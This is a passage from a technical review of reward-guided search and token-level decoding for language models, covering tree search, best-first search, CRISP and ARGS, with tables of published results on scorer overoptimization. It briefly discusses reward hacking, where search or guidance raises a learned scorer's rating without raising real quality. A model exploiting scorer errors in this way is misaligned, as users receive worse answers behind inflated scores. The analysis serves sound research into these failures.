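The program selects the first opening. The policy continues with "60 × 2 = 120 dollars" and finishes with the answer 120, which the scorer rates at 0.10. The opening's average falls from 0.70 to (4 × 0.70 + 0.10)/5 = 0.58. Its total is now 0.84, while the second opening's total has risen to 0.89, so the program tries the second opening next. A beam search that had kept only the first opening could not have switched to the second.

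After the last simulation, the program can return the highest-scoring finished answer, take a vote among the finished answers, or follow the most visited branches from the root.

### Where the scorer enters

The evaluation phase can use a learned scorer in two ways. A value model can score the new prefix directly, which needs no rollout but depends on the model's forecast of the remaining steps. Or the policy can complete the answer and the scorer can judge the result. This avoids the forecast but uses more tokens.

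Some systems combine value estimates with step scores. AlphaLLM, which Wei and colleagues survey, also scores the finished answer and gives each node a weighted sum of the three.

The backup rule also affects overoptimization. According to Wei and colleagues, systems for mathematics typically run 16 to 128 rollouts and back up the average or sum of their scores, while systems for code typically back up the maximum. The maximum suits code that a test suite can check, because one passing program is enough. With a noisy scorer, however, taking the maximum reintroduces the winner's curse, since it favors rollouts whose scores are too high by chance.

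### Averaging and concentration

Averaging reduces random error, as it does for rollout labels. Averaging 16 independent rollouts cuts the standard deviation to a quarter of its single-rollout value. The lookahead search that Snell and colleagues tested had to rely on a single rollout.

The benefit is smaller when the scorer makes related errors on rollouts that begin with the same text. If any two of these errors have correlation ρ, the error in the average of n rollouts has standard deviation

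σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With ρ = 0.25, averaging 16 rollouts reduces the error to 0.54σ, compared with 0.25σ if the errors were independent, and adding more rollouts cannot reduce it below 0.5σ.

Repeated visits then concentrate the search on the branches that the remaining error favors. Suppose two branches are equally likely under the policy and have true values of 0.6 and 0.5, but the scorer overrates the worse one by 0.2. Their averages settle at 0.6 and 0.7. With c = 1, the selection formula sends the worse branch about 71% of the first 100 visits, 87% of the first 1,000 and 95% of the first 10,000. The better branch would have gained visits in the same way if the scorer had ranked the two correctly, so a larger budget makes the search follow the scorer's ranking more closely whether or not that ranking is right.

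Averaging also does not protect the final choice if the program returns the single highest-scoring answer. That amounts to best-of-N over all the rollouts, most of which come from branches the scorer already favoured.

### Deeper search in Atari games

Before deriving the beam-search limit described above, Dalal and Hallak had found a similar problem in Atari games. *Improve Agents without Retraining* (Hallak, Dalal and colleagues, 2021) added search to trained agents that already played at a superhuman level. The search tried every sequence of d actions in an exact simulator, added the rewards from each sequence to the agent's own value estimate for the final state, and played the first action of the sequence with the highest total.

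The search simulated future states exactly, yet it often lowered the agent's score, sometimes to the level of random play. The drop was largest at depth 1. In one frame of the game Breakout, the ball was falling and moving left was the best action. The agent preferred left without search, but the one-step search moved right. The agent was about to lose, so its low value for the state after moving left was accurate. It overestimated the values of the states that followed the other actions, which it had rarely encountered in training.

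The agent and the one-step search chose the same action in only 18% of states in Breakout and 2% in Frostbite, another game. Hallak and colleagues explain the losses by assuming that value errors have standard deviation σₒ after the agent's preferred action and a larger one, σₑ, after any other. With A possible actions and search depth d, taking the maximum then favours the other actions by about

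√(2 log A) × (σₑ√d − σₒ√(d − 1)) − (σₑ − σₒ)/2,

before a discount for the distance into the future. For σₒ = 1, σₑ = 2 and a depth of 2, this comes to 2.5 with four actions and 3.9 with the 18 actions of Frostbite, the game where search did the most damage.

Their correction subtracts this amount from every branch that does not begin with the agent's preferred action. They estimate the two error sizes from how much the agent's value for an action changes after looking one step ahead, and tune the strength of the penalty. With the correction, scores rose steadily with depth and more than doubled by depth 4. In Asteroids, however, uncorrected search worked just as well.

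The precedent supports the idea that search favors states that a value model scores incorrectly, but deeper search has an advantage in Atari that it lacks in text, because each extra step in the simulator replaces part of the learned estimate with exact reward. A partial answer to a mathematics problem earns no reward until it is complete, so search relies entirely on the learned score at every depth before then.

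### Best-first search

Greedy best-first search keeps a list of prefixes it has not yet continued. It repeatedly takes the highest-scoring one, samples several continuations from the policy, scores them and adds them to the list. It stops when the prefix it takes is a finished answer.

Best-first search uses no averaging or exploration bonus, so one low score can block a good path. Before the search can continue from a correct step that scores 0.80, it must continue every prefix on its list that scores higher, along with any of their continuations that also score higher. PRMs often give high scores to steps that make no progress, so the search can use up its budget on restatements of the problem.

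### A comparison on 23 problem sets

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, by Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, compares these methods on 23 sets of mathematics problems, from grade-school exercises to AIME. The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the scorer was the 7-billion-parameter PRM from the same series. The table gives average accuracy over the 23 sets, average rank among the methods (lower is better) and the total tokens the policy generated.

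| Method | Accuracy (%) | Average rank | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, by last step score | 72.7 | 3.13 | 82 |
| Majority vote over 8 answers | 71.4 | 4.43 | 82 |
| Beam search, by latest score | 71.8 | 3.83 | 202 |
| Beam search, by cumulative score | 71.9 | 4.00 | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 | 3.26 | 894 |
| Best-first search | 46.0 | 10.09 | 652 |
| Best-first search, adjusted for depth | 48.1 | 10.00 | 680 |

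Neither beam search nor Monte Carlo tree search differed significantly from best-of-8, but tree search generated about 11 times as many tokens, so it was a poor use of computation. The experiment did not include best-of-N with a matching number of tokens, so it can't show which method would perform better at the larger budget.

Tree search's lower average is due to a single problem set. On MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions, tree search scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Over the other 22 sets, tree search averaged 73.0% and best-of-8 averaged 72.6%. Tree search was the best or joint best method on six sets, more than any other method. The 42-point gap on MMLU-STEM looks more like a fault specific to those questions than a general weakness, so the two methods are best treated as tied, although tree search uses much more compute.

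Best-first search failed mainly because it often did not finish. It reached a complete answer on only 52.7% of problems, compared with 97.8% for Monte Carlo tree search. Even on GSM8K, where best-of-8 scored 96.4%, best-first search scored 46.3%. The depth adjustment, which was meant to favour longer prefixes, multiplies each score by M − d, where M is the maximum depth and d is the prefix's depth. As printed, the formula favours shorter prefixes, because the multiplier shrinks as the prefix grows.

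Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi also designed a search that tries to maximise the PRM's score at each step. It keeps sampling candidates as long as the expected improvement in the best score exceeds a fixed threshold. This search reached 70.5% accuracy. A version that lowered this threshold early on used about 60% more tokens and reached 71.4%. Choosing the best of 20 candidates at each step, instead of the best of 6, changed accuracy from 71.6% to 71.2%. Pursuing higher PRM scores therefore brought little benefit, but the differences are too small to show that it reduced accuracy.

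### Scores that predict less early on

To explain why search did not help, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi measured how well the PRM's scores predicted whether the final answer would be correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. They conclude that the PRM does not reliably estimate how much an early step contributes to success.

Some of that fall would occur even with a perfect value model. The correlation between a perfect value and the eventual outcome equals the standard deviation of the values divided by that of the outcomes. This correlation is low early in a solution, when most values are close to the policy's average success rate, and rises to 1 by the end, when every value is 0 or 1. The final correlation of only 0.5 is therefore clearer evidence of a weak scorer. The correlation ten steps earlier also comes from unusually long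 solutions, since the best-of-8 answers averaged 9.7 steps.

Unreliable scores for partial answers can't explain the tree search result, because this version of Monte Carlo tree search used the PRM to score only finished answers. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi suggest that this is why it had the best average rank of the search methods. But best-of-8 used the same kind of score, and tree search gained no clear advantage from its many extra rollouts. The remaining possible explanations are that the PRM scored finished answers inaccurately and that the answers lacked variety. Eight independent samples included a correct answer on 79.8% of problems, so better selection alone could have added 7 points to best-of-8.

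### Easy questions and rare wrong answers

In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied when reward models do harm. They tested Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B as policies, with one outcome reward model and one PRM from the Skywork series, using both best-of-N and Monte Carlo tree search.

They first sorted the MATH-500 questions by how often the policy answered them correctly in ten attempts. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy, in percent, when selecting from 128 answers.

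| Difficulty for the policy | Majority vote | Outcome reward model | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 98.8 | 99.4 | 88.3 |
| 2 | 98.8 | 92.8 | 71.1 |
| 3 | 80.4 | 69.6 | 78.6 |
| 4 | 49.2 | 58.5 | 53.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | 5.3 | 17.3 | 21.8 |
| All questions | 65.4 | 67.8 | 62.2 |

This way of measuring difficulty favours voting on easy questions. If the policy is right more than eight times in ten, a vote over 128 answers will almost always be right too. But the pattern also appeared with MATH's own difficulty levels, which do not depend on the policy. The PRM trailed the vote by 14 points on the easiest of these levels and led by 9 on the hardest.

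Tree search with 32 rollouts showed the same trade-off. When Li and colleagues returned the search's highest-scoring answer, it did worse than an ordinary majority vote on the two easiest groups of questions. Voting among the tree's answers helped on easy questions and hurt on hard ones.

With the outcome reward model, scores peaked at 64 samples for tree search and 32 for best-of-N. Tree search scored 64%, 65%, 67% and 65% at 16, 32, 64 and 128 samples, while best-of-N scored 64%, 67%, 66% and 63%. The drops after the peaks are too small to establish a decline, but coverage kept rising, so the searches were finding more correct answers without returning them.

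Li and colleagues trace the plateau to rare mistakes. For most questions, the wrong answer with the highest score appeared fewer than five times among the samples. They suggest that reward models train on a narrow range of answers and misjudge unusual ones. But part of the pattern could arise even if the scorer treats rare and common mistakes alike. If most wrong samples contain mistakes that seldom recur, the top-scoring wrong answer will usually be rare.

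Accuracy was highest with about five continuations per node and a depth of 3 to 5, and fell when the tree was wider. A very large exploration weight of 10 also reduced accuracy. Exploration is meant to stop the search from committing to an overrated branch, but it also gave the program more unusual answers to choose from, and the program returned the one with the highest score.

### Grouping answers before scoring them

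Their remedy, CRISP, applies the scorer to groups of finished answers:

1. The policy writes 16 complete solutions.
2. The program groups them by final answer. If they all agree, it returns that answer.
3. It adds up the normalised scores within each group, so that a rare answer needs a very high score to win.
4. It takes the opening step or steps of the best solutions in the leading groups, and the policy completes new solutions from there.
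5. It regroups all the solutions and repeats the process with longer openings, for a small number of rounds.

Over five runs on MATH with Qwen2.5-3B and the PRM, CRISP averaged 76.8%, Monte Carlo tree search 71.4%, beam search 69.8% and best-of-N 65.2%. In a separate comparison on MATH, CRISP used about 11,500 tokens per problem, roughly as many as best-of-N, while tree search used 18,000 and beam search 27,000.

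With the PRM, CRISP's accuracy fell from 78% to 76% without early stopping, to 75% without grouping, and to 72% when the policy built solutions one step at a time instead of completing them from a prefix. Fewer rounds of selection thus seem to have mattered more than grouping. CRISP did not remove the plateau, however. With the outcome reward model, it scored 69% with 16 samples, 72% with 32, and 69% with 64 and 128.

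### A value model trained with its policy

Tree search has produced its most favourable results with a value model trained alongside the policy it guides. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, produces such a value model, which developers usually discard after training. Liu, Cohen and colleagues kept it and used it to score new nodes without rollouts.

In the main test, a GPT-2 policy had to continue a negative text in a positive tone, using at most 20 tokens. The search ran up to 50 simulations before choosing each token. The table shows how often the result was positive and its perplexity under a larger GPT-2 model, which serves as the measure of fluency (lower is better).

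| Method | Positive (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| PPO policy alone | 52.4 | 3.57 |
| Best-of-50, value model chooses | 51.5 | 3.56 |
| Best-of-N, reward model chooses | 72.2 | 3.58 |
| Tree search with value model, 10 simulations | 79.0 | 2.85 |
| Tree search with value model, 20 simulations | 82.9 | 3.08 |
| Tree search with value model, 50 simulations | 86.7 | 3.42 |
| Tree search with reward model, 50 simulations | 81.0 | 3.80 |
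| PPO policy after nine times more training | 86.3 | 4.12 |

The main best-of-N baseline was weak because it used the value model, which is trained to score partial texts, to choose among finished ones. When the reward model chose instead, the baseline was stronger and tree search's lead fell from 35 points to about 15, which is still large. Replacing the value model with the reward model inside the tree lowered tree search's score by 6 points, as expected if a scorer for finished texts is less reliable on partial ones.

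More simulations raised the success rate and made the text less predictable, although it remained more predictable than the policy's ordinary output. The success rate measures the same reward that PPO trained the policy to maximise, so it can't show overoptimization by itself. Human judgements provide a separate check. For positive continuations, people found the search's text closer to the desired sentiment in 49% of comparisons and the policy's in 27%. For negative continuations, they also preferred the search's text on sentiment (47% to 29%), but they preferred the policy's on fluency (44% to 34%) and relevance to the prompt (50% to 30%). At least for negative continuations, the search improved sentiment partly by sacrificing fluency and relevance.

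Two details of the method limit how far the search can exploit the scorer. Its value for each step includes a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before PPO training. Liu, Cohen and colleagues warn that dropping this penalty increases the risk of reward hacking. They also start each new child's Q at its parent's value instead of zero. PPO values can be in the tens, so if Q started at zero, they would far outweigh the exploration bonus and the search would follow the first child it scored. Starting at zero lowered the success rate by at least 7 points and made the outputs less varied.

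By a simple estimate, running 50 simulations per token makes generation about 100 times slower, although reusing parts of the tree reduces the slowdown. The texts were also very short, so the value model had only a few tokens to predict. On chatbot responses of up to 256 tokens, tree search raised the average reward only from 1.72 to 1.75, and its win rate in human comparisons was 5 percentage points higher than the policy's.

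### Why DeepSeek abandoned both methods

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports unsuccessful attempts to use PRMs and tree search early in the model's development. It gives three reasons for abandoning PRMs. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, the paper argues that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it requires additional resources.

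They raise two objections to tree search. Text offers far more possible continuations than a game like chess, so they limited how far the search could expand each node, which could leave it stuck on mediocre solutions. They also found it hard to train an accurate enough value model, which matters because the value model guides every step of the search. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, this difficulty kept the model from repeatedly improving itself through search.

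These are reasons not to build a training process around the two methods. Reinforcement learning updates the policy thousands of times against the scorer, so it has far more opportunity to exploit the scorer's errors than a search on one question does. The researchers also say that their failures do not prove that the methods can't work. *DeepSearch* (2025), for example, uses tree search during training with rewards that a program can check.

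*DeepSeek-R1* describes voting and tree search at inference time as possible complements to long reasoning, but gives a figure only for voting. A majority vote raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 79.8% to 86.7%. At least one of 64 samples was correct on 90.0% of the problems, so a perfect scorer choosing among the samples could have beaten the vote by only 3.3 points, or one problem in 30.

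## Token-level guidance by rewards and values

A scorer can also guide decoding one token at a time. To choose each token, the program multiplies each candidate's learned score by the *guidance weight*, adds the result to that candidate's log-probability, and samples from the adjusted probabilities. It generates one answer and keeps one prefix, so the strength of selection depends on the guidance weight instead of a search budget. A weight of zero leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged, while a very large weight makes the choice of token depend almost entirely on the scorer.

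### The ideal rule

Suppose every finished answer y earns a reward r(y). Guidance usually aims to sample answers with probability proportional to

P(y) × exp(w × r(y)),

where P(y) is the policy's probability of the answer and w is the guidance weight. Reinforcement learning has the same target when it maximises reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the original policy.

To write such an answer token by token, the program needs the target's probability for each possible next token v. This is the total weight of all answers that continue the prefix with v, divided by the total weight of all answers that continue the prefix in any way. Let M(prefix) be the average of exp(w × r(y)) over the policy's continuations of a prefix. The division then gives

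target probability of v = P(v | prefix) × M(prefix + v) / M(prefix).

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the program only has to multiply each token's ordinary probability by M(prefix + v) and rescale the results to add up to 1. When the rescaled probabilities are multiplied over a whole answer, each M in a numerator cancels the M in the next token's denominator. This leaves P(y) × exp(w × r(y)) divided by a constant, which is exactly the target.

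Steering each token can take far fewer samples than drawing whole answers, as in the earlier 100-symbol example. But M is hard to compute because it is an average over every possible ending. Estimating it with eight rollouts for each of ten candidate tokens would take 16,000 rollouts for a 200-token answer. A large w makes the estimate less accurate, because a few endings with very high rewards can dominate the average, and eight rollouts will usually miss them.

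### What practical methods use instead

Practical methods replace M with a learned score. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) handles attributes that a finished text either has or lacks. For each candidate next token, a classifier reads the prefix ending in that token and predicts the probability that the finished text will have the attribute. The program multiplies the token's probability by that prediction. If the predictions are exact, then by Bayes' rule the output follows the policy's distribution restricted to texts with the attribute.

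Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, used ratings between 0 and 1 instead of a yes-or-no attribute. They trained a small GPT-2 model to predict a text's rating from every prefix, with the error at the tenth token counting ten times as much as the error at the first. During decoding, the method adds w times the predicted rating to the score of each of the k most likely tokens. This model reads from left to right and can reuse its earlier computation, so it added about 3% to the computation needed to run a 65-billion-parameter policy. With GPT-2 Large as the policy, it multiplied the computation by 3.4.

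*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* trains a scorer to predict the average final reward and compares two training methods. One gives every prefix the reward of the answer it came from, much as Yu, Gao and Wang did for mathematics. The other trains the scorer to match, for each unfinished prefix, the average of its own predictions one token later, weighted by the policy's probabilities, and uses the real reward only for finished answers.

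*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) applies an ordinary reward model, trained only on comparisons between finished answers, to unfinished text.

Controlled Decoding would differ from the ideal rule even with a perfect predictor of average reward, because it uses exp(w × average reward), while the ideal factor is the average of exp(w × reward). Suppose the policy has calculated that the baker has 60 rolls and starts the next line with "60". If a minus sign comes next, 90% of continuations reach the correct answer of 104, compared with only 25% after a multiplication sign, because the policy then usually leaves out the unsold rolls. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows how strongly each rule favours the minus sign, on top of the policy's own preference.

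| Guidance weight | Ideal rule | Controlled Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 times | 1.9 times |
| 5 | 3.5 times | 26 times |
| 25 | 3.6 times | 11 million times |

The ideal factor cannot exceed 90/25, or 3.6, because even a large weight removes only wrong answers from the target and leaves the right answers that follow the multiplication sign. Under Controlled Decoding, a large weight turns sampling into picking the top-scored token, so a small scoring error can decide the choice.

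*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* proves that its rule is optimal for a different goal, which weighs expected reward against divergence from the policy one token at a time and assumes that the policy writes the rest of the response without guidance. For right-or-wrong rewards, a predicted success rate p gives the ideal factor, M = 1 − p + p × exp(w), for any weight w. For other rewards, a developer could train the scorer on exp(w × reward), but would need a new scorer for each weight.

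### One choice at three weights

Now suppose a scorer with one bad error guides the same choice. The policy gives the minus sign a probability of 30%, the multiplication sign 65% and the plus sign 5%. The scorer rates them 0.80, 0.50 and 0.90. A plus sign never leads to 104, so its score is far too high. The program multiplies each probability by exp(w × score) and rescales the results so they sum to 1.

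| Guidance weight | Minus | Times | Plus | Average score | Chance of reaching 104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (policy alone) | 30% | 65% | 5% | 0.61 | 43% |
| 1 | 36% | 58% | 7% | 0.63 | 47% |
| 5 | 57% | 27% | 16% | 0.73 | 58% |
| 25 | 33% | 0% | 67% | 0.87 | 30% |

As the weight increases, the average score keeps rising, but the chance of a correct answer rises and then falls below the policy's own. This is overoptimization with a fixed set of three candidates. At moderate weights, the policy's low probability for the plus sign limits the effect of the error, but at a weight of 25 the error outweighs it.

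If the program always takes the top token instead of sampling, its choice switches abruptly as the weight increases, from the multiplication sign to the minus sign at 2.6 and then to the plus sign at 17.9. As in step-level search, overrating every candidate by the same amount would have no effect.

### Reward models trained on whole answers

ARGS depends on a reward model that has never had to judge unfinished text. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, show why that is a problem. The standard training method shows the model two finished answers and minimises

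−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a score difference into a probability. Only the scores of finished answers appear in this formula. Rashid and colleagues prove that training can therefore reach its optimum with any scores at all on the prefixes. In their extreme example, the model gives every prefix a score of 0 and scores only the finished answer. Guidance then does nothing until the last token, when there is almost nothing left to decide.

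The theorem establishes what the training permits, but a real network may still generalise sensibly from finished answers to nearly finished ones. Rashid and colleagues checked this on 40 pairs of human-written summaries. They cut ten pairs at a quarter of their length, ten at half and ten at three quarters, and left ten whole. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model agreed with them 80% of the time on whole summaries but only 50%, 43% and 50% of the time on the cut ones, no better than guessing. The figures are rough because there were only ten pairs at each length and ties were left out.

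Rashid and colleagues' remedy keeps the same loss but applies it to prefixes. If one answer beat another, its first i tokens count as better than the other's. With enough data, the difference between two prefix scores then gives the odds that an answer with the first opening beats an answer with the second. These odds describe the answers in the training data, which may differ from those the policy generates. Rashid and colleagues also prove that the resulting rule does not match the ideal one for any single target. An exact match would require summing over all possible endings.

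The table compares average rewards on three tasks. A reward model trained on whole answers, separate from the one that scored prefixes, computed these rewards. Standard errors were between 0.1 and 0.3.

| Task | Policy alone | ARGS | Scorer trained on prefixes | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | −0.11 | 1.57 | 2.36 | 2.20 |
| Dialogue | −1.42 | −0.97 | −0.88 | 0.17 |
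| UltraFeedback instructions | −0.18 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.15 |

Training on prefixes clearly helped with summaries, but its gain over ARGS in dialogue was within the margin of error. Best-of-10 did far better than either method on the last two tasks. It won 53% of dialogue comparisons judged by GPT-4 against the prefix-trained scorer, which won 36%. Best-of-10 takes more computation because it generates nine extra answers, while token-level guidance in the dialogue test added about half the computation of generating one.

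Results with newer models are similar. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested token-level guidance on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, before any instruction training, and scored the outputs with a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, ARGS lowered Qwen's average reward from 1.81 to −9.57 and left Llama's almost unchanged. A scorer trained on prefixes raised Qwen's average to 5.53 and Llama's from −17.96 to −8.52.

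The comparison with ARGS is not entirely fair, because the prefix scorer learned from an 8-billion-parameter reward model and ARGS used much smaller ones. But Qwen did worse with guidance from the small reward models than with no guidance, most likely because their scores on unfinished text were misleading or carried too much weight.

### What happens as the guidance weight grows

Khanov and colleagues tested different reward weights on a set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model as the policy. The average reward rose and then fell as the weight increased, and at high weights the responses also became less relevant to their prompts. Scoring 40 candidates per token instead of 10 made little difference. The results below use the setting they chose, a weight of 1.5 and 10 candidates.

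| Method | Average reward | Diversity | Similarity to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest token, no guidance | 5.73 | 0.619 | 0.544 |
| ARGS, top-scored token | 6.87 | 0.670 | 0.526 |
| ARGS, sampled token | 6.56 | 0.772 | 0.525 |

Diversity here measures how rarely a response repeats its own phrases. Because the same reward model both guided and graded the text, the later decline is not overoptimization in the full sense. At high weights the program failed even to raise the learned score of its finished answers. Khanov and colleagues suspect that it favoured immediate reward over the quality of the whole response, as one would expect from the theorem about prefix scores.

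Rashid and colleagues graded the summaries in their sweep with a different reward model from the one they used for guidance. The table gives the grading model's average reward for each weight and number of candidate tokens.

| Candidates per token | Weight 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 3.31 | 3.65 | 3.72 | 2.20 |
| 10 | −0.02 | 3.35 | 3.88 | 3.88 | 2.65 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 1.04 | 2.07 | 2.21 | 2.88 |

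With 5 or 10 candidates, the reward levels off between weights of 1.5 and 2.0, then drops by more than a point, well outside the reported uncertainty of 0.2 to 0.3. With 15 candidates, the reward is still rising at 2.5, although Rashid and colleagues describe 2.0 as the best weight in every row. The 15-candidate pool did worse at most weights, perhaps because it included less likely tokens that the scorer overrated.

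The overlap between different summaries of the same post stayed between 0.24 and 0.31 for all weights up to 2.0, with no clear trend, so tracking diversity would not have revealed the drop in judged reward. The sweep also omits the guiding scorer's average, so it is unclear whether the learned score kept rising while the judged reward fell.

Deng and Raffel measured fluency instead. They guided GPT-2 Large away from toxic text and graded 20-token continuations with a separate toxicity classifier. Raising the weight reduced toxicity but made the text less predictable to a larger GPT-2 model. Guiding text towards positive or negative sentiment involved the same trade-off, so the best weight depends on how much fluency a user will give up.

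Guidance weights from different papers are not comparable because the scores have different scales. A rating between 0 and 1 with a weight of 5 can multiply the odds between two tokens by at most exp(5), or about 148, while a reward model with unbounded scores has no such limit. Divergence from the policy is a better common scale, and *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* uses it to plot its results. When the reward was response length, which a program can measure exactly, token-level guidance achieved more reward for a given divergence than three methods that retrain the policy.

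When the reward was helpfulness and harmlessness and a larger language model judged the responses, token-level guidance improved little on those methods. Using the same scorers to choose among blocks of tokens helped substantially, but best-of-K on whole answers was still better. One likely reason is that the prefix scorers were less accurate than the reward model used to train them. On pairs of finished responses, they picked the one people preferred 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

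Results also got worse as blocks were shortened from 32 tokens. A scorer can probably tell two 32-token continuations apart more easily than two that differ by a few tokens. But part of the effect may come from how the paper calculates divergence. For blocks, it uses an upper bound from Beirami and colleagues that grows with the number of blocks. The candidates for a short block are often identical, so the true divergence can be far below the bound, and plotting short blocks at the bound makes them look worse than they are.

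The paper considers only divergences below 10 nats, on the grounds that policies show clear signs of overfitting to the reward at higher divergences. Its curves therefore leave out the range where a decline would be most likely.

Hu and colleagues more recently varied the guidance weight on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and a 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model. They guided every token and tried weights from 0.5 to 4, along with an extreme setting that selected among the candidates using only the scorer. A larger weight did not reliably improve the judged reward, and it significantly lowered both Qwen models' results on AlpacaEval. The policy's next-token probabilities became more concentrated as the weight rose from 0.5 to 4, even where the reward had stopped improving.

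### Errors that build up without maximization

Token-level sampling avoids the winner's curse because it never takes a maximum, but it can still go wrong even when the scorer's errors are small. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives two constructed examples.

In the first, the policy writes a, b or c with equal probability at every position, and the target excludes every answer that contains a c. A perfect scorer would make a and b equally likely at every position. Suppose the scorer is perfect except that it rates any prefix ending in a too highly, by a factor of 1 + ε. The program then picks a with probability

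(1 + ε) / (2 + ε)

instead of one half. With ε = 0.1, this is 52.4%.

One such choice has little effect, but the bias has the same direction at every position, so the surplus of a's grows in proportion to the answer's length. The natural variation in the number of a's grows only with the square root of the length. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance between the actual and intended distributions grows at least in proportion to ε × √length, until it approaches its maximum. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of answers. The table gives approximate distances for ε = 0.1.

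| Length in tokens | Distance from the target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 100 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

At 10,000 tokens, the program almost never produces a typical answer from the target, even though no score is wrong by more than 10%. If answers were 100 times as long, the scorer would have to be ten times as accurate to keep the distance from the target the same.

Every answer in this example still earns full reward, because none contains a c. The mix of answers drifts, which matters to anyone who needs representative samples, but the example does not show that individual answers get worse. They would get worse if the scorer slightly overrated a kind of token that lowers quality, such as filler, because the same arithmetic would then apply to the amount of filler.

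In the second example, each token is 0 or 1 with equal probability without guidance, and the reward grows with the number of 1s. The target makes each token a 1 with probability 73%. The scorer returns the correct value of the prefix without its last token, so both candidates for the next token get the same score. Guidance therefore has no effect, and the program writes a 1 only half the time. The scorer is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.9, and its scores closely track the quality of the growing answer. A test that compared its scores across whole prefixes could easily miss the fault, because guidance depends entirely on differences between prefixes that share all but their last token.

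The delayed score is useful because it shows whether the previous token was a good choice. By then the program has already committed to that token, so Rohatgi and colleagues propose an algorithm that can go back and erase it.

Rohatgi and colleagues also show that the distance does not grow with length if the scorer's values are consistent. Values are consistent when the value of each prefix equals the average value of its continuations one token later, weighted by the policy's probabilities. A consistent scorer with errors is a perfect scorer for a slightly different target, so the program samples exactly from that target. The scorer in the first example is not consistent, because it adds a bonus after every "a" that its earlier values do not include.

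The backwards training method in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* trains a scorer towards the same kind of consistency. But the guarantee doesn't directly apply, because the method makes average rewards consistent and then exponentiates them, and the results may not be consistent.

### Guiding only some of the tokens

Most tokens in an answer are nearly determined by the text before them. After "5 × 12 =", for example, a competent policy gives almost all its probability to 60. A scorer can add little at such a point and can make the answer worse. If the policy gives one token a probability of 98% and another token 0.2%, guidance with a weight of 5 raises the second token to 23% when its score is one point higher.

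Hu and colleagues therefore switch guidance on only when the policy is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities,

−Σ P(v | prefix) × log P(v | prefix),

which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the program adjusts the ten likeliest tokens in the usual way. Otherwise it samples from the policy unchanged. The best threshold was close to 1.0 across model families and sizes. With natural logarithms, an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 and an even choice among three has 1.10.

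In nearly all the tests, the judged reward peaked when the program guided between 20% and 80% of tokens. This comparison somewhat favors partial guidance, since the peak of a curve can't be lower than its endpoint at 100%. But guiding randomly chosen tokens did worse than guiding those the policy was uncertain about, so weaker guidance alone doesn't explain the benefit. Guiding only the opening tokens worked fairly well on harmful requests, where the policy is most uncertain at the start of its reply, but poorly on ordinary instructions.

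The next table shows AlpacaEval results from two judges. The Skywork reward model's scores have no fixed scale, while GPT-4o rated 100 responses from 1 to 10.

| Policy | Judge | No guidance | All tokens | Uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | 2.55 | 4.16 | 6.20 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-4o | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | Skywork | 2.39 | 9.70 | 11.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-4o | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
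| Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | −12.50 | 1.54 | 1.37 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-4o | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 |

For Qwen3-4B, guiding every token raised the Skywork score by more than 7 points but the GPT-4o score by only 0.01. This gap suggests reward hacking, although Hu and colleagues take the agreement between the judges as evidence against it. The guiding scorer had learned from another reward model in the Skywork series, so the Skywork judge may share some of its errors. Guiding only uncertain tokens raised both scores, making Qwen3-4B the clearest case in the table where selective guidance helped. On harmful requests, guiding all tokens and guiding only some gave similar results with either judge.

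Selective guidance also saves computation. Scoring ten candidates for only a fifth of the tokens takes an average of two scorer passes per token instead of ten, and the method roughly matched best-of-8 with that fraction of tokens guided. Combining it with best-of-N cut sampling time by factors of 5.5 to 18.9 at similar judged quality, though keeping the scorer loaded alongside the policy about doubled memory use.

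The standard way to train a scorer fits every prefix's score to the reward of the finished answer. Hu and colleagues found that this produced nearly constant scores after the first few tokens, so they required only that the average score over an answer's prefixes match the reward. When they inserted three nonsense words halfway through a response, the new scorer's scores fell much more sharply than the standard scorer's. The new scorer was less sensitive than the standard one to the same words at the very beginning.

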